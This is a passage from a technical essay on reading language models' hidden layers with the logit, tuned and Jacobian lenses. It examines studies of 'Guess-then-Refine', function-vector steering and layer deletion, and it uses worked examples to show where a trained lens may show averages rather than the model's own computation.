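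Belrose and colleagues also tested whether disturbing a hidden state changes the lens's prediction and the model's final output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a different text. They measured each resulting change as the log ratios of new to old probabilities, giving rare words less weight, and scored the match by the cosine similarity between the two changes. If the vocabulary contained only "cat" and "dog", a swap that doubled the odds of "dog" in the lens and tripled them in the model would score 1. A swap that doubled the odds in the lens but halved them in the model would score −1.

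They call this score stimulus-response alignment. It was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The score would rise with depth in almost any model, because fewer layers remain to make the output differ from the reading. The difference between the lenses is more informative, though their scores are not perfectly comparable because each lens was tested on its own ten directions.

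### The best output without any information

A translator at an early layer may find little that helps it predict the final output. It must still produce a distribution, and the objective determines which one is best. Suppose the decoder can't tell any contexts apart, so it must use the same distribution $q$ everywhere. Let $\bar p = \mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$ be the model's average final distribution. Splitting $\log (p_x/q)$ into $\log (p_x/\bar p) + \log (\bar p/q)$ and averaging over contexts gives

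$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p_x\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p_x\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = \bar p$. So the best output without any information is the average of the model's final predictions.

In an example with three equally likely contexts and a vocabulary of "the", "Paris" and "enzyme", the model's final distributions are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), which average to about (0.43, 0.28, 0.28). A decoder with no information about the context would always rank "the" first, although the model does so in only one of the three contexts. "The" has the highest average because it gets a probability of at least 0.2 in every context, while each content word is likely in only one.

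If the decoder can tell some contexts apart, its best output is the average within each group it can't separate. In the example, the readings then change as follows:

| What the decoder can separate | Top word in each context | Expected KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the, the, the | 0.88 bits |
| The second context from the other two | the, Paris, the | 0.32 bits |
| All three contexts | the, Paris, enzyme | 0 bits |

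If these rows were three successive layers, the lens would show a common word giving way to more specific ones, and the divergence would fall smoothly to zero. This could happen without any layer containing a guess, as long as the contexts became easier to separate from one layer to the next. A translator can get close to the first row by making $A_l$ small and relying mostly on $b_l$, in which case the common word comes from the translator and not from the hidden state.

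With the tuned lens, a divergence that falls across layers shows that later hidden states contain more of what an affine map needs to predict the final output, but not that the model itself holds a provisional prediction and revises it.

### Common words in the first layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025, revised 2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues describe almost exactly this pattern and interpret it as the model's own behaviour. In their "Guess-then-Refine" account, early layers produce common words as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them as information about the context builds up. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, gave them to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and read every layer with the tuned lens.

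At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first in more than 75 per cent of the passages, but only 33 per cent of the model's final predictions were among those ten. In Llama3-8B the shares were about 57 and 30 per cent. When one of the ten common tokens ranked first at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the model's final prediction was a different token in almost 80 per cent of cases.

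Gupta and colleagues explain that common words are the best guess when little information is available, and that pretraining naturally leads models to this strategy. The first claim is the result derived above. The second is less secure, because pretraining scores only the final output, whereas training the translator scores a guess at every layer.

They did consider whether the lens was responsible. In one control, they averaged each vocabulary token's probability over many passages and compared the tuned lens's averages with those of the final output. The averages matched, which rules out a lens that gives common words too much probability overall. But a decoder with no information about the passage would also pass this control perfectly, because it would always output the average final distribution. In the three-context example, the decoder and the model both give "the" an average probability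 of 0.43, but "the" is the decoder's top token in all three contexts and the model's top token in only one.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that an artefact of the lens should appear at every layer, since the translators all use the same loss, whereas common words dominate only the early readings. This would count against a lens with a fixed preference for common words. But the same pattern would appear if the lens defaulted to an average prediction when a layer contained little usable information, because later layers contain more.

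In another control, they retrained the lens and cut the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000, to about that of much rarer words. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top reading in the early layers, so the translator had not favoured it simply because it had more influence on training. Whether this result counts against the averaging explanation depends on how they applied the cut, which they describe only briefly. They may have left out most of the positions where the model predicted "the", in which case averaging would still produce this result. For example, if the model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 in each of ten contexts and gives 0.8 to a different content word in each, the averages are 0.2 for "the" and 0.08 for each content word. A decoder that predicts these averages always ranks "the" first, although the model never does. Alternatively, they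 may have shrunk the term for "the" in the KL sum at every position. A decoder without information would then almost stop predicting "the", so its continued frequency would be evidence against the averaging explanation.

With the logit lens, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that early readings in the same models were mostly tokens from outside the thousand most common. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, and note that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens, far more than any other. They are probably right, but then the only evidence for an early statistical guess comes from the lens that is trained to make the best prediction it can from each hidden state. A useful further control would be to feed the translator a hidden state from an unrelated text. If common words still ranked first about as often, we could learn little from them about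 the hidden state.

Early tuned-lens readings don't always show common words. In one example from Mamba, Paulo and colleagues found that the lens returned the input tokens in the early layers, which they attribute to Mamba's weight tying. In other models, too, the current token is available from the start, so a good translator can at least use statistics on which word tends to follow it.

This may partly explain a result from Gupta and colleagues, who recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction ranked first. Determiners reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. Averaging would produce this difference, since a decoder that always predicts "the" is right from the first layer whenever the model will eventually predict "the". They recognised that word frequency was a problem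 and turned to factual questions with answers of several tokens. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. A fixed preference for common words can't explain that ordering. But once the model has written "New", "York" is easy to predict from that token alone, so later tokens may need less context as well as less refinement.

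### Copying a hidden state into another task

Gupta and colleagues also studied tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with answers A to D, and a sentiment test, with answers like "positive" and "negative". The tuned lens suggested that the valid answers rose to the top ranks by the middle layers, and that the model then chose between them in the later layers. The researchers placed the transition between these two phases at the first layer where the top ranks contained only valid answers.

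They checked this by patching, which meant copying hidden states from runs on the sentiment task into runs on MMLU and letting the remaining layers finish. If the copied state comes from an early layer, the layers after it should still be able to adapt to the new question, because they get information about it through attention. A state from a later layer may already restrict the output to the sentiment answers. The test uses only the model's own layers, so a translator can't influence the result.

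In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the lens's transition layer predicted well where the change appeared under patching, so the two phases in these models are unlikely to come entirely from the lens. In Llama3-8B, the lens put the transition too late. Around that point, its top readings for sentiment included "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, and its top readings for MMLU often included only three of the four letters, or had one of them in lower case. The model had apparently narrowed down the type of answer before the lens showed the exact set of permitted answers.

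The patching experiment, though, is about when a model settles on a type of answer, whereas the guesses in "Guess-then-Refine" appear at the first layer, in ordinary text. Evidence for the two phases therefore doesn't support the claim about common words.

### What changes with the lens

Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to decode vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model. They took the top words for each vector and scored how similar those words were to one another, using a separate set of word embeddings. A high score suggests that the vector stands for a coherent group of words. As a control, they repeated the test with randomly shuffled weights, where any structure in the readings had to come from the lens.

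The random vectors scored about 0.07 under the logit lens and between 0.12 and 0.15 under the tuned lens, which is higher than nearly all the real vectors had scored under the logit lens. The translator probably moves almost any input towards directions that the unembedding maps to related words. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the comparison with random matrices is necessary. In their figures, the gap between real and random is larger with the tuned lens for five of the eight kinds of vector and smaller for three, although they describe it as consistently larger. For one part of the MLP weights, the real vectors scored 0.163 under the tuned lens and the random ones 0.153.

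The choice of lens can also change where a computation seems to begin. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) decoded the updates of a specially built 12-layer model as it completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Words related to the answer appeared only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens, which decoded layer 5's update as "opposite". Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute the abstract structure and the last layers select the word.

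This comparison uses a single prompt, and the two lenses were read at different positions. Oskin read the logit lens at the position of the prediction, but the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant words for each update. With about a dozen positions to choose from, some would look relevant by chance. At layer 3, "worst" was fifth in a list that began with "confusion", "highlight" and "main".

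A larger comparison in *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It measured how often each lens's top word was the correct next token, over 204,800 tokens and in another 12-layer model:

| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
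| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

How much earlier the tuned lens detects a prediction than the logit lens depends on the accuracy threshold. The tuned lens reaches 9 per cent accuracy at layer 0, and the logit lens reaches it at layer 6. At 30 per cent, the tuned lens is only one layer ahead, reaching it at layer 9. Its large lead is therefore at an accuracy that requires little information. According to Gupta and colleagues, "the" alone makes up 4 to 5 per cent of tokens, so a decoder that always answered "the" would beat the logit lens at layer 0. With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly in the early layers and faster in later ones.

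The same data show a problem with counting the first correct reading. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer in 47 per cent of cases, but the final output was right in only 39 per cent. So for at least 8 per cent of tokens, an earlier reading was correct and the final prediction was wrong. The model may have lost a good prediction in some of these cases, while in others an early default such as "the" was probably right by luck.

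Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to count how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its answer to a multiple-choice question stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model had settled on that answer. The correlation was positive in all eleven tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66, and higher than with the logit lens in eight of them. The translators had no access to the training history, so the depth the lens measures seems to reflect real difficulty. But averaging could also explain the correlation, because a barely trained model also tends to favour common words. If a question's final answer happens to be the default one, it will look settled early both in training and across the layers, even if the question is no easier.

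The untrained lens works better for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector to the hidden state would change the output most. The logit lens found the best layer, or came close, for four of five groups of tasks, and the tuned lens for only one. For analogies, the tuned lens picked a layer three too early, where steering had just 8 per cent of the best layer's effect. An added vector reaches the output through the model's own layers and unembedding, without a translator, so information that becomes visible only after translation may not yet be in a form the output can use.

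The translator's contribution is also limited. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of task and model, and counted a task as decodable if the right answer was among a lens's top ten words in more than 10 per cent of cases at any layer. The logit lens met this standard in 56 combinations, and the tuned lens added only one more. If translators could produce answers by themselves, the tuned lens should have added more. The result shows that the choice of lens rarely affects whether an answer is readable at some layer, but because the test accepts any layer, it doesn't show whether the lens affects how early the answer becomes readable.

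*LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to the vectors that represent parts of an image in a language model. The tuned lens increased the share of interpretable readings by at most 1.8 percentage points, and did worse than the logit lens in three of four models. This may be partly because a translator is trained to predict what the model would output at each position, and the output at an image position need not describe that part of the image.

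Tests on sequences whose true probabilities are known give better evidence that the tuned lens reveals something in the middle layers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The researchers trained the lens only to imitate the language models' final outputs, but its readings from early and middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than those outputs were. They conclude that these layers already contain a nearly optimal prediction and that later layers move slightly away from it, perhaps because patterns learned in pretraining override it.

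Averaging could also produce part of this improvement. Suppose the true probabilities of two symbols are always (0.5, 0.5), but the model's final output is (0.7, 0.3) in half the contexts and (0.3, 0.7) in the other half. A decoder that can't tell these contexts apart outputs (0.5, 0.5), which matches the true probabilities even though no layer of the model computed it. One could separate the two explanations by averaging the model's final outputs over contexts with the same true probabilities and checking whether the middle-layer readings are still closer to the true probabilities than these averages are.

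## Reading middle layers by their effect on later output

A trained lens shows whatever best predicts the model's output, even if the model has not computed it yet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried a lens that needs no training. Their Jacobian lens uses a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, to measure how much a small change to a middle hidden state changes the final ones. In Claude's middle layers, it often shows concepts that appear neither in the text nor in the model's next word.

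### An average derivative

Suppose we nudge one number in the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. If the nudge is very small, each change is proportional to it, and these proportions make up the Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions in a thousand texts resembling pretraining data:

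$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $t'$ is the position of the final hidden state, which can be the present position or any later one. The lens multiplies a hidden state by this average and applies the model's own output map:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(J_l h_l)\,W_U$$

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $J_l$ set to the identity matrix. In the two-dimensional model that rotated its vectors, a later layer that turns every vector back by 90 degrees has the same derivative as the matrix that the tuned lens would learn. The Jacobian lens therefore also recovers "cat".

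Unlike the tuned lens, this method has no constant term, because a constant doesn't change when the middle layer's activations are nudged. So if the later layers always add (0, 0.5), it underrates "dog", as the logit lens does.

A derivative also describes only small changes. Suppose a later layer raises the score of "cat" by 1 whenever a certain number in the hidden state is positive. A small change to that number almost never changes the score, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere, although the model uses the number. Averaging can hide effects too. If the later layers turn a vector 90 degrees to the left in half of all texts and 90 degrees to the right in the other half, the average matrix is zero.

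In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared average and individual Jacobians in four open language models. The average's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, did not resemble those of the matrices that went into it.

### Predicting an output and causing it

An example with one number per position shows how the derivative differs from a trained map. Suppose the final score for "Paris" is $h + 2z$, where $h$ measures how strongly the current position indicates France and $z$ measures the same thing at an earlier position. Attention in later layers will move $z$ to the current position but has not done so yet. The two numbers are usually correlated, with $z = 0.5h$ plus noise unrelated to $h$.

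A trained lens takes only $h$ as input. The final score is on average $h + 2(0.5h) = 2h$, so the best linear prediction has a slope of 2. The derivative of the final score with respect to $h$ is 1, because changing $h$ can't affect anything at an earlier position. When $h$ is 1, the trained lens predicts 2, and half of that is an estimate of what information the model still holds elsewhere will contribute. If $z$ is 0 in a particular text, the lens still predicts 2, but the model's final score is 1.

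This is one way a trained lens can skip intermediate computation, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to do so on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. Belrose and colleagues' erasure test of the tuned lens might miss this because it compared how the lens and the model ranked directions by importance. A lens that doubled the importance of every direction would still have a perfect rank correlation with the model.

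The Jacobian lens estimates what the hidden state contributes to the output, so its distance from the final output is not a fair measure of its quality. In the example, it gives 1 for a score that averages 2, so it is not the better predictor.

Yan and colleagues (2026) suggest that the Jacobian lens is approximately a least-squares fit. They rely on Stein's lemma, which says that for a variable with a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best linear fit. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their numbers can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The "Paris" example gives a second reason for doubt. Even if $h$ and $z$ are perfectly Gaussian, the slope is 2 and the derivative is 1, because the fit leaves out $z$. The slope and derivative would be equal only if the fit included the hidden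 states at every relevant position, or if the states at other positions were uncorrelated with the current one.

### Concepts between the input and the output

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading 25 evenly spaced layers and numbering them as percentages of depth. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. They showed recognisable concepts from about 38 per cent onwards, then switched at about 92 per cent to the word the model was about to produce.

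In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top reading was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

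An arithmetic example shows the contrast with refinement most clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At around 71 per cent of the depth, the lens ranked 21 first, the result of the addition in brackets. About eight percentage points later it ranked 42 first, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The model needs 21 as an intermediate result to reach 49, so 21 is not a rough guess at the answer. However, all three numbers had risen in the ranking together before they separated. The model may have started to favour 49 early, or it may only have become more likely to output a number of any kind.

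Intervention experiments suggest that the model uses these concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the hidden state's component along the "spider" direction with an equivalent amount of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

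The swap could also have worked if the "ant" direction contained a little of "6". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, by a median of about 17 per cent, which is hard to explain if both swaps worked by changing the answer directly.

A risk of circularity remains, because the lens defines its directions by their effect on output. The researchers therefore built a second set of directions without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each one into a part that the lens's directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance but changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also held the lens's directions for the concept at their original values, the remainder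 changed the answer in 6 per cent of trials.

The paper interprets these concepts as a "global workspace", an idea from theories of consciousness, but the readings and swaps don't depend on that interpretation. All this evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, offers Jacobian-lens readings for models with public weights, so outsiders can at least look for similar concepts in those.

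### The noise in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early noise means that the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers contain little that the model could put into words, or that the lens fails to read what is there.

One of their measurements suggests that the lens is at least partly responsible. For each vocabulary token, the lens has a direction in the residual stream that depends on $J_l$ and the unembedding but not on the text. In the early layers, these directions occupied only a small part of the space, which limits how many concepts the lens could distinguish, whatever the hidden states contained. Cancellation would have this effect, because an early hidden state passes through many later layers that may treat it differently depending on the text.

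The lens can still reveal some information there, however. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". When the embedding was purely one country, its name appeared in the readings after only a few layers. With mixtures, the readings became clear only from about 38 per cent of the way through the model.

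They also followed these mixtures without the lens, by measuring where each hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two pure countries. In the early layers, a 60–40 mixture stayed roughly 60 per cent of the way along. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth, it was close to the state for one country or the other. So something in the model changes at the depth where the lens readings become meaningful. But the experiment only shows the model settling on one of two countries, and earlier layers may still represent other concepts that the lens misses.

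### Whether the model still thinks in predictive space

If GPT "thinks in predictive space", as nostalgebraist suggested, its middle layers should hold increasingly good guesses about the next word. Readings like "orange" and "spider" don't necessarily contradict this, because the lens's design favours such concepts over the next word.

The average covers effects on every later position as well as the present one. It could include 5,050 pairs of positions in a text of 100 tokens, and the two positions are the same in only 100 of them. If every pair counts equally, about 2 per cent of the derivatives measure effects on the present position. Suppose a hidden state raises the score of "cup" by 5 at the present position and not at all afterwards, and raises the score of "kitchen" by 0.1 at each of the next 99 positions. Averaged over all 100 positions, "cup" gains 0.05 and "kitchen" gains 0.099,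 so the lens would rank "kitchen" higher even though the model is about to output "cup".

Ostrow and colleagues worked out this preference mathematically. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in the hidden state, they write the size of its averaged effect as a product:

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect at individual later positions. The second, $\rho_\tau$, is the fraction that survives averaging over those positions, and the third, $\rho_c$, is the fraction of what remains that survives averaging over contexts. If a direction's effect alternates between +1 and −1 from one position to the next, then $a$ is 1 but $\rho_\tau$ is 0, and the lens doesn't respond to it. For a steady effect of 0.2, $a$ is only 0.2, but all of it survives the averaging. The lens therefore responds more strongly to lasting content, such as the topic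 of a document, than to content that changes with every word.

They tested the theory on a small transformer trained to predict sequences generated by hidden values that moved around rings at chosen speeds. From the task's settings, they could predict the order in which the lens would rank the directions for these values. They also proposed versions of the lens that give more weight to faster-changing effects, which would help check how much of a reading depends on the original lens's bias toward slow ones.

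The lens favours lasting effects, which weakens one piece of evidence from Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that the top reading in the middle layers often stayed the same across neighbouring positions, and took this as a sign of abstract content. A lens that selects lasting effects should produce some of this persistence anyway. But that selection can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same kind of average in the early layers and found almost no persistence there.

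The concepts don't seem to come from averaging effects over future positions. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold when they compute effects on the present position only. They also found that the logit lens, which involves no averaging, shows much of the same content, though less reliably and mostly in later layers.

Averaging over contexts is harder to rule out as a cause. In most texts, a hidden state that represents a spider makes the model more likely to write "spider". In the question about webs, the later layers turn it into "8", but that step is specific to the question and contributes little to an average over a thousand other texts. The lens thus shows what a hidden state would usually lead the model to write. This makes intermediate steps visible, but it also means that "spider" in the reading does not show that "spider" is a candidate for the next word.

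The reading switches to the next word in the last layers partly because of how it is computed. At the last layer, the derivative is the identity at the present position and zero at all later ones, so $J_l$ is a multiple of the identity. The normalisation removes the multiple, so in any transformer the reading at this layer equals the model's output. In the layers just before it, few attention steps remain to carry information to later positions, so the present position gains weight in the average and the reading shifts towards the next word.

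Researchers still have to determine empirically how late and how sharp the switch is. In Sonnet 4.5, the top readings rarely matched the model's next word in the early layers. The match rate rose gradually through the middle layers, then jumped in the last few. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers, so the jump is unlikely to come only from averaging over future positions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of it. Next-word predictions also sometimes appear before the boundary.

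The readings also cover only part of each hidden state. Combinations of about 25 of the lens's directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Explaining little variance doesn't by itself make that part unimportant, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the average Jacobian selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of it. But the rest of the hidden state could still contain a next-word prediction that the lens shows poorly.

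Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions. After the swap, the model answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings during both tasks, but only the question about authors depended on that direction.

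Erasing the ten strongest of the lens's directions at each position changed most predictions in ordinary text far less than it changed answers to questions with several steps. The smaller effect on ordinary text is partly by design, because the experiment spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next words. Even so, continuing ordinary text seems to rely mostly on parts of the hidden state that the lens doesn't capture well, and the idea of predictive space came from this kind of text.

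The results from Claude therefore count against the strongest version of nostalgebraist's suggestion, that middle layers hold only rough guesses at the next word. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the prediction improves gradually while the same hidden states also carry intermediate results and lasting topics.

### Vectors that steer without containing the answer

Function vectors raise a different problem for lenses because they can change a model's output without resembling the words in it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf made such vectors for twelve tasks, including naming a country's capital and putting verbs into the past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, he averaged the hidden states at the end of 15 prompts that included worked examples, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without examples. Adding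 the difference to the hidden state of a new prompt without examples often made the model perform the task.

He then looked for cases where steering worked more than 10 per cent of the time but the answer reached the logit lens's top ten no more than 10 per cent of the time at any layer. In a comparison that included trained translators, 14 pairs of task and model fit this description. The translators raised the lens's success above 10 per cent in only one pair, from 4.7 to 12.8 per cent, when Llama-3.1-8B Instruct had to name a word's first letter.

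Nadaf concludes that the gaps aren't caused by middle layers using different coordinates from the last one, but his translators were too limited to show this. They were diagonal, so they could stretch and shift each number in the hidden state but couldn't combine one number with another. In the two-dimensional rotating model, the first number of the correct vector is the second number of the rotated one. If the two numbers vary independently, a diagonal translator, unlike the full tuned lens, can do no better than ignore the hidden state and return an average.

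A failure with such a restricted translator is weaker negative evidence than a failure with one that can rotate, because a weaker decoder has more ways to fail. Nadaf argues the opposite. He also trained his translators to reproduce the final hidden state, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the output distribution. He minimised squared error on about 8,000 examples, and the layers with the largest corrections tended to become less readable. The 13 remaining gaps therefore don't show that the full tuned lens would fail.

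A stronger decoder found some of the missing answers. Nadaf trained a small two-layer neural network to name the answer from the hidden state, and compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers. The first network closed five of the ten gaps in his main comparison. Three of the other five involved naming an object's colour. The task had only about eight colours, so a decoder with ten guesses could list nearly all of them whatever the object was, and the networks trained on shuffled answers did just as well as those trained on the correct ones. We therefore can't tell from these three cases whether the hidden state contained the colour.

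The network also missed answers that the logit lens found. For plurals in Gemma-2 Instruct, the right word was in the logit lens's top ten 90 per cent of the time, but never in the network's. Nadaf tested the network on words it had not seen in training, so it may never have learned to produce the plurals it needed. For the same reason, its failure on synonyms, another of the five cases, is weak evidence.

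Some of the gaps also have a simpler explanation. The lens comparison used hidden states from runs without steering, in which the models often couldn't do the task, so the lens had little chance of finding the right answer. Averaged over eight ways of phrasing the prompt, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital in 8 per cent of cases without steering and in 66.5 per cent with it.

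Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs, and the results differed between models. For object colours in Mistral Instruct, the lens's success rate rose from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. For capitals in the base Llama model, it did not exceed 7.8 per cent at any layer. The Llama result is puzzling at face value, because the logit lens gives the model's actual output at the last layer.

The scoring probably explains much of this difference. The lens had to find the first token of the answer at the end of the prompt, whereas steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. A model that continued "The capital of France is" with "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test and could fail the lens test. The steering test was even looser for first letters, since a single letter can easily appear by chance in an unrelated word.

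When Nadaf decoded function vectors through the unembedding, even those that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy gave fragments like "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5 per cent of the top fifty tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which function vectors did decode into sensible words, so the result may depend on how researchers extract the vectors. But no function vector could hold the answer to a particular question, because the same vector is used for every question in the task. It can turn "walk" into "walked" and "sing" into "sang" only if later layers combine it with the verb.

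On average, the vector for capitals worked best at around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in the base Llama model. A hidden state at that depth can determine that the model will name a capital before it contains any guess about which one.

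## Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting or swapping layers tests the idea of step-by-step refinement without a lens, because the model's own layers still produce the output. If neighbouring layers do similar work, these changes should do little damage. Language models do still predict the next token surprisingly well on average. But this can also happen when the layers do quite different work, and a model that has lost a single layer may fail at simple arithmetic.

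### Image networks as collections of paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer residual network to sort small photographs into ten categories. Its layers formed 54 modules, each of which added its output to its input. After training, the researchers deleted one module at a time, so that its input passed through unchanged. Almost none of the deletions had a noticeable effect, though deleting one of the few modules that change the size of the representation did modest damage. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any one of its layers left VGG doing no better than chance.

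They explained the difference by writing out the sum. With two modules, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

In a residual network with two modules, information can reach the output through both modules, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. Each additional module doubles the number of paths, so 54 modules give $2^{54}$. Deleting a module breaks half of these paths and leaves the rest intact, whereas deleting any layer from VGG breaks its only path. Veit and colleagues therefore compared the residual network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

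Two more experiments fit this comparison. Deleting more modules at random raised the error smoothly, from about 6 per cent for the full network to around 20 per cent with ten modules missing and much higher with twenty missing. Swapping more random pairs of modules, including pairs far apart, also raised the error smoothly.

The damage from deleting a module, though, depends more on the size of its update relative to the vector it joins than on the number of paths removed. Suppose each module adds a tenth of its input, so that it multiplies the vector by 1.1. Deleting one module removes half the paths but shrinks the output by only 9 per cent. If each module instead added a full copy of its input, the deletion would still remove half the paths, but it would also halve the output.

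Veit and colleagues also found that long paths contribute little to training. The training signal weakened roughly exponentially with each module it passed through, and almost all of it came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 per cent of the total. When they retrained the network with only 23 random modules active at each step, its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 for normal training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) described a 14-layer network with ten residual functions side by side in each block. It had as many parameters as the 110-layer network and nearly the same error, 6.42 per cent compared with 6.61 and 6.37 for two versions of the deeper network. Sorting these photographs evidently doesn't require many steps in sequence. These results don't show how a trained deep network does it, or whether the same holds for harder tasks.

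Greff and colleagues offered refinement as another explanation for the deletion results. Members of an ensemble contribute independently, while a layer that refines an estimate depends on the estimate it receives. Under either explanation, a network could still work after a layer is deleted.

### The same experiments in transformers

Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time. Only the first layer proved crucial, and they describe the rise in perplexity from deleting any other layer as "nearly imperceptible".

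Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each altered model on a million tokens of varied text and compared its output with the intact model's. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original top predictions. The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* gives the same range. This range must exclude changes to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer. Results were similar on three standard benchmarks.

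At the low end of the range, 72 per cent, deleting a single layer still changes more than a quarter of the model's top predictions. This suggests that the neighbouring layers couldn't fully replace what the deleted layer did.

Lad and colleagues think the first layer is so important because it acts as an extension of the embedding, depending only on the current token. This is true of the first MLP in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention, but not of the whole layer, since attention can already read other positions. A study of Mamba, which uses no attention, gives their idea some support. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used prompts in which two of three friends give someone a necklace, and the model has to name the third friend as the recipient. Of the model's 48 layers, numbered from 0, they could not remove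 layers 0 and 39. They then looked for small sets of layers that could do the task if only those layers moved the correct information between positions. Layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of these sets, so it seems to matter mainly for what it does to each token separately.

They could also remove about half the layers with little loss of accuracy by repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal did the least harm, and they found similar robustness in the smallest GPT-2. But they chose the deletions by their effect on this one task, so other tasks may need the removed layers. They also warn against concluding that all the remaining layers share one set of coordinates, because the model might tolerate most deletions even if it used one set before layer 39 and another after it.

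### How fragile the last layer is

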